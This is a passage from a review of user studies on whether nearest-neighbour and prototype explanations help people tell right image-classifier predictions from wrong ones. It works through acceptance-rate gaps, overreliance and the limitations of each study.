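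The result also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If only 50 of the 100 predictions were right, the lenient viewer would make 67.5 good decisions on average and the strict viewer 77.5. They would tie at an accuracy of 75%. Researchers often test people on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions to observe enough errors. A display that does best in such a test may do worse than another display when the classifier is right 90% of the time.

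The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions doesn't depend on this mix. The lenient viewer accepts 95% of right predictions and 60% of wrong ones, a gap of 35 points. The strict viewer's gap is 55 points, and someone who accepts everything has a gap of 0. Accepting a system's wrong predictions too readily is called overreliance. If examples raise both acceptance rates equally, viewers rely on the system more but are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

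### Nearest neighbours compared with heatmaps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared nearest neighbours with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that seem most important. They recruited 320 people online, 161 to judge a ResNet-34's predictions on ImageNet and 159 to judge its predictions on Stanford Dogs, a set of images of 120 dog breeds.

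Everyone saw the image, the predicted label and the softmax confidence. One group saw nothing else at that point, one also saw the three nearest training images of the predicted class, and three groups also saw different heatmaps. Each group had at least 30 people, and each person answered 30 questions that counted. A third of the test images were labeled correctly, a third were labeled incorrectly, and a third were adversarial, meaning they were altered slightly to make the network fail.

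| Display | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did best, and their lead over two of the heatmap groups was statistically significant. On dog images, people shown neighbours did significantly worse than those who saw only the classifier's confidence.

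This loss came from the adversarial dogs. Their neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the real one, and people accepted the wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated results for unaltered images alone, weighted to match how often easy and hard cases occur in the full collection. On these images, people shown neighbours decided correctly on 82.9% of the dogs. An automatic rule that accepted every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.5 scored 81.1%, and people shown confidence alone or heatmaps scored lower than the rule.

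On unaltered ImageNet images, people who saw only the confidence reached 84.8% accuracy, and showing neighbours raised this by about 4 points. In one case, the network had labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the neighbours showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. In another, the animals were partly hidden, and close-up pictures of African hunting dogs helped people confirm that the label was right.

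Before every question, all groups saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images that the network had confidently and correctly assigned to it. The confidence-only group is therefore not a true control without examples, and the experiment measures how much the *nearest* images help beyond typical ones.

A small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers gave a similar result. The six who used neighbours decided correctly 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who used GradCAM. The follow-up did not include a group that used neither.

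### When examples only increase trust

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tests whether marking the matching parts of images helps people judge predictions. It introduces two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which match patches by different methods. Each takes the 50 training images nearest to the new one, reranks them by their five best pairs of matching patches, and has the top 20 vote on the label. The viewer sees up to five of those 20 images, all from the predicted class, with boxes around the matching patches. These images and patches contributed to the prediction, as premise 3 requires.

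The comparison included a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, in which the 20 nearest images vote, and an ordinary ResNet-50 without an explanation. About 60 people used each display on each dataset, and half of the predictions they judged were right. The table gives the results for CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs. Two of the rates are calculated from the overall accuracy and the even split between right and wrong predictions. The last two columns combine the rates with each classifier's accuracy on the full test set.

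| Display | Right accepted | Wrong rejected | Gap between acceptance rates | Good decisions per 100 images | If a system accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 31.1 points | 83.0 | 85.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 29.5 points | 87.1 | 85.5 |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 84.9% | 50.3% | 35.3 points | 79.7 | 85.0 |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 39.4 points | 80.5 | 83.3 |

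People who saw plain neighbours accepted more right predictions and more wrong ones, by about the same amount. They trusted the classifier more without getting better at recognising its errors. With CHM-Corr, people accepted fewer predictions of both kinds, but the drop was larger for wrong ones, so they got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

At the classifiers' real accuracy, though, the plain-neighbour display would lead to the most good decisions, and only it would do better than accepting every prediction. This assumes that people would accept right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the experiment, but someone who knows that a classifier is usually right might accept more of its predictions. CHM-Corr would still be the better choice if accepting a wrong prediction did enough harm.

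Nguyen and colleagues suggest that plain neighbours mislead people because the search selects pictures that resemble the whole image, whether or not the label is right. In one example, both classifiers labelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's more varied pictures rejected it. People may also have become suspicious when a box marked part of the background.

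The groups judged different images and predictions, which weakens comparisons between classifiers. For example, people without an explanation were most accurate on ImageNet, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for people shown plain neighbours, but the predictions they judged may have been easier. The best evidence that marking the matching patches with boxes helps comes from groups that used the same classifier with the boxes hidden. On birds, hiding the boxes lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 65.7% for CHM-Corr and from 67.6% to 64.1% for EMD-Corr. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference.

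Nguyen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the system accepted confident predictions automatically and people judged only the rest. Average accuracy across the four classifiers rose from 85.8% to 87.9% on ImageNet but stayed at 86.8% on birds. Most people can recognise everyday objects without help but can't identify 200 bird species.

### Belief in wrong predictions from prototypes

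Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested explanations made of prototypes as well as heatmaps in *HIVE*. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct class. The bird studies hid the species names, so people had to rely on the explanations.

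With ProtoPNet, people believed 73.2% of the right predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones, a gap of 19.6 points. With ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks for one prototype at each step, they believed 66.0% and 62.8%, a gap of 3.2 points. When people chose among four species for images that the network had classified correctly, they were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. People with GradCAM heatmaps reached 71.2%, but the displays worked differently, so this comparison is less certain.

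Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. But they had no group without explanations, because people would have had nothing to judge by once the names were hidden, so the results don't measure how much of the belief the prototypes caused. The 53.6% for ProtoPNet is also not reliably different from the 50% expected by chance.

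*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's design, arguing that people give unreliable answers when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also points out that HIVE omits the strength of each match and sorts prototypes by class, whereas many part-prototype networks use the strengths and consider all the prototypes together. The objection to ratings applies less to the four-way choice, which has one correct answer. The missing strengths could matter in both tasks, since a weak match might have warned people that a prediction was wrong. Kim and colleagues had simplified the display because people in their pilot studies found the full explanations too complex.

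The same participants liked having explanations. On average, they would choose a model without them only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. They rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", and lowered that rating after learning how well they had done.

### Neighbours from several probable classes

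If all the examples come from the predicted class, viewers may not realise that another class would match better. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared showing five neighbours from the predicted bird species with showing one neighbour from each of the five species the classifier ranked most probable. Two members of the team had also worked on the 2021 and 2022 experiments, so the three studies are not fully independent.

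The researchers recruited 60 people from their own institution who had no special knowledge of birds. Thirty-three saw only the predicted species and 27 saw five species. Each person judged 30 predictions, drawn from 300 right and 300 wrong ones.

| Result | Five neighbours from the predicted species | One neighbour from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
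| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Gap between acceptance rates | 13.3 points | 29.1 points |
| Correct decisions in the experiment | 54.6% | 64.6% |

In one example, the classifier predicted that a bird was a Caspian tern. People who saw only Caspian terns tended to accept the label because the pictures resembled the new bird. People who also saw other terns learned that several species look much the same. They rejected more predictions, both right and wrong, but the gap between the two rejection rates was larger. This shows that they were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

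The lead of 10 points is probably a little too large, because the people who saw one species apparently judged slightly more wrong predictions than right ones. With equal numbers of each, their overall rate would have been 56.6%, the average of their rates for right and wrong predictions, and the lead would have been 7.9 points.

The ranking reverses at the classifier's real accuracy of 88.6%. With these rates, people would make about 83 correct decisions per 100 images when shown neighbours from one species and about 76 when shown neighbours from five. Accepting every prediction would give 88.6. With five species, people would accept about 3 fewer wrong predictions per 100 images but reject about 10 more right ones, so that display is preferable only if accepting a wrong prediction is more than about 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that showing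 several classes could reduce people's confidence too much, especially when they have to decide quickly.

The paper overstates overreliance in the 2022 experiment, reporting that people who saw plain neighbours accepted wrong bird predictions 81.5% of the time. The rejection rate in that experiment implies 66.8%. The 81.5% figure is apparently the share of all predictions, right and wrong, that those people accepted.

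A program can also compare an image with examples and use the result to choose a label before anyone sees the examples. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to estimate whether two images show the same species. It compares the new image with its nearest neighbour from each of the ten most probable species and multiplies the classifier's probability for each species by the result. This raised accuracy on birds from 85.8% to 88.6%, and by about 11 points for three weaker classifiers, but the process took about seven times as long.

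Another way to reduce overreliance is to show clearer examples of the predicted class. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* proposes showing three training images with very low loss, since these tend to be clear examples of their class. The method is meant for people who can't read the digits of Kannada, an Indian script. If a network mistakes one digit for another, the nearest images of the predicted class may be badly written digits that look like the input. Clear examples would make the mismatch easier to see.

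### Recent studies and medical images

In *EPIC* (2025), people who saw prototype explanations for ImageNet and bird photographs usually agreed with right predictions but had difficulty identifying wrong ones, much as in the earlier experiments. In another test, they saw explanations for the two most probable classes and did better than chance. The tasks were different, so the results don't show how much comparing the two classes helped.

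Some studies don't measure whether explanations help people make good decisions. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people rated whether the images shown for a prototype had a part in common, and tried to find that part in new images. This tests whether people understand a prototype, but not whether they can recognise a wrong prediction. In *ProDG* (2026), people rated prototypes from 1 to 5 and chose which of two explanations better matched an image, one from the classes the network found most probable and one from random classes. A random class is usually much easier to rule out than a similar one, such as another species of tern.

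Medical studies can also fail to test whether examples help people catch wrong predictions. *ProtoSSL* (2026) uses prototypes to explain diagnoses based on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Participants judged whether a prototype was a good example of the predicted diagnosis and whether its match with the new recording was "convincing". A wrong diagnosis can come with a convincing match, so these answers don't measure whether people would have caught the error.

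*Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) comes closer to a clinical decision. Four pathologists with 3 to 16 years of experience diagnosed tissue slides before and after seeing the five most similar slides from a collection. The effect varied with the task and the pathologist, but the pathologists agreed more often afterwards. Agreement helps patients only if the shared diagnosis is right, so one of the study's measures is the number of cases that at least three of the four diagnosed correctly. Four pathologists are too few to show how the average pathologist would respond. A second look at a slide might also change a diagnosis, even without similar slides.

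Some evidence from outside image classification also favours examples. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier experiments in which people used a classifier's advice on tabular data and text. Examples were the only type of explanation that improved overall performance in either experiment. The paper then repeats the tasks with language models in place of people. Results from language models may help researchers choose which displays to test, but they can't replace a test with the people who will use the displays.

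### Explaining what is new in an image

The experiments on accepting and rejecting labels used images from classes that the classifier knew. In *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*, Lee and Wagstaff (2019) studied explanations of novelty instead. Their program, DEMUD-VIS, repeatedly selects the image in a collection that it can reconstruct least well from those it has already selected. It then generates two pictures from the network's embeddings, one showing the content it could reconstruct and the other showing what was left over. For a yellow daisy, the first looked like a pile of lemons and the second emphasised the flower's dark centre and the texture of its petals. Because the program generates these pictures instead of retrieving examples, the study is only indirect evidence about showing known images.

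Lee and Wagstaff showed people 20 images from ten mostly yellow classes, such as bananas, lemons and school buses, and asked whether each image contained a new type of object, a new aspect of a familiar type, only unimportant new details, or nothing new. They randomly assigned people to see the images alone or with the generated pictures, labelled "known content" and "new content".

Of the 399 people who responded, 280 finished. About 159 finished without explanations (80% of that group) and about 121 with them (61%). Those who finished with explanations also tended to have more education. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

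A made-up example shows how much unequal dropout could matter. Suppose 100 people start in each group, and 80 finish in the group without explanations but only 61 in the group with them. If 40 of the 80 and 37 of the 61 call an image new, the explanations seem to raise the share from 50% to 61%. But if another 19 people had finished with explanations and none of them had called the image new, that group's share would have been 37 out of 80, or 46%, which is lower than the share without explanations.

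Lee and Wagstaff expected explanations to make people more certain and more likely to notice novelty. People who saw explanations answered "not sure" about four times as often as those who didn't, though such answers were rare in both groups (30 of 2,420 versus 9 of 3,180). They were not significantly more likely overall to say that an image contained a new type of object.

The explanations seemed to affect answers about particular images. People who saw them were more likely to report a new type of object in three images from classes that had already appeared. Those images showed corn with a green can, a daisy with a yellow centre, and very green bananas. People who saw the explanations were also less likely to report a new type in three images whose classes were new.

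Lee and Wagstaff consider the increased attention to differences within a class a benefit, and it could be for a scientist looking for unusual specimens. For someone deciding whether an object belongs to a known class, both changes are for the worse. The three new classes appeared early in the survey, and Lee and Wagstaff suggest that people had not yet learned to interpret the generated pictures. More practice might help, but the survey did not test this.

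### Judging labels on novel images

When a cat-dog classifier labels a fox, the only good decision is to reject the label. We can't infer how often people would do so from how often they rejected wrong bird predictions. When a bird classifier makes an error on a familiar species, the right species is usually among its other guesses. One of the bird classifiers in *PCNN* had the right species among its ten most probable in 98.6% of cases, so an example from that species could often reveal the mistake. The cat-dog classifier has no fox class from which to draw such an example.

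The digit examples from Stoica and colleagues were case studies without participants. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested people under unfamiliar conditions, using a program that drives a simulated racing car. Of two groups of 25 people, one saw prototypes of the program's decisions and the other saw no explanation. The paper reports that prototypes helped people anticipate failures without making them more confident overall. This is encouraging, because the prototypes could have made people trust the program more in situations it could not handle. But predicting when a car will leave the track is quite different from noticing that an animal belongs to none of the listed classes.

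A more direct test would mix correct predictions, errors on known classes and images of unknown classes, and count participants' decisions for each group separately. Some images should be ones that participants can't identify without help, such as unfamiliar plankton, since most people can recognise a fox without examples. To test premise 5 for the scores, the researchers could show some participants only the trust or novelty score, some only the examples, some both and some neither. That would show whether the examples help people use the score or just make them more willing to accept the label.
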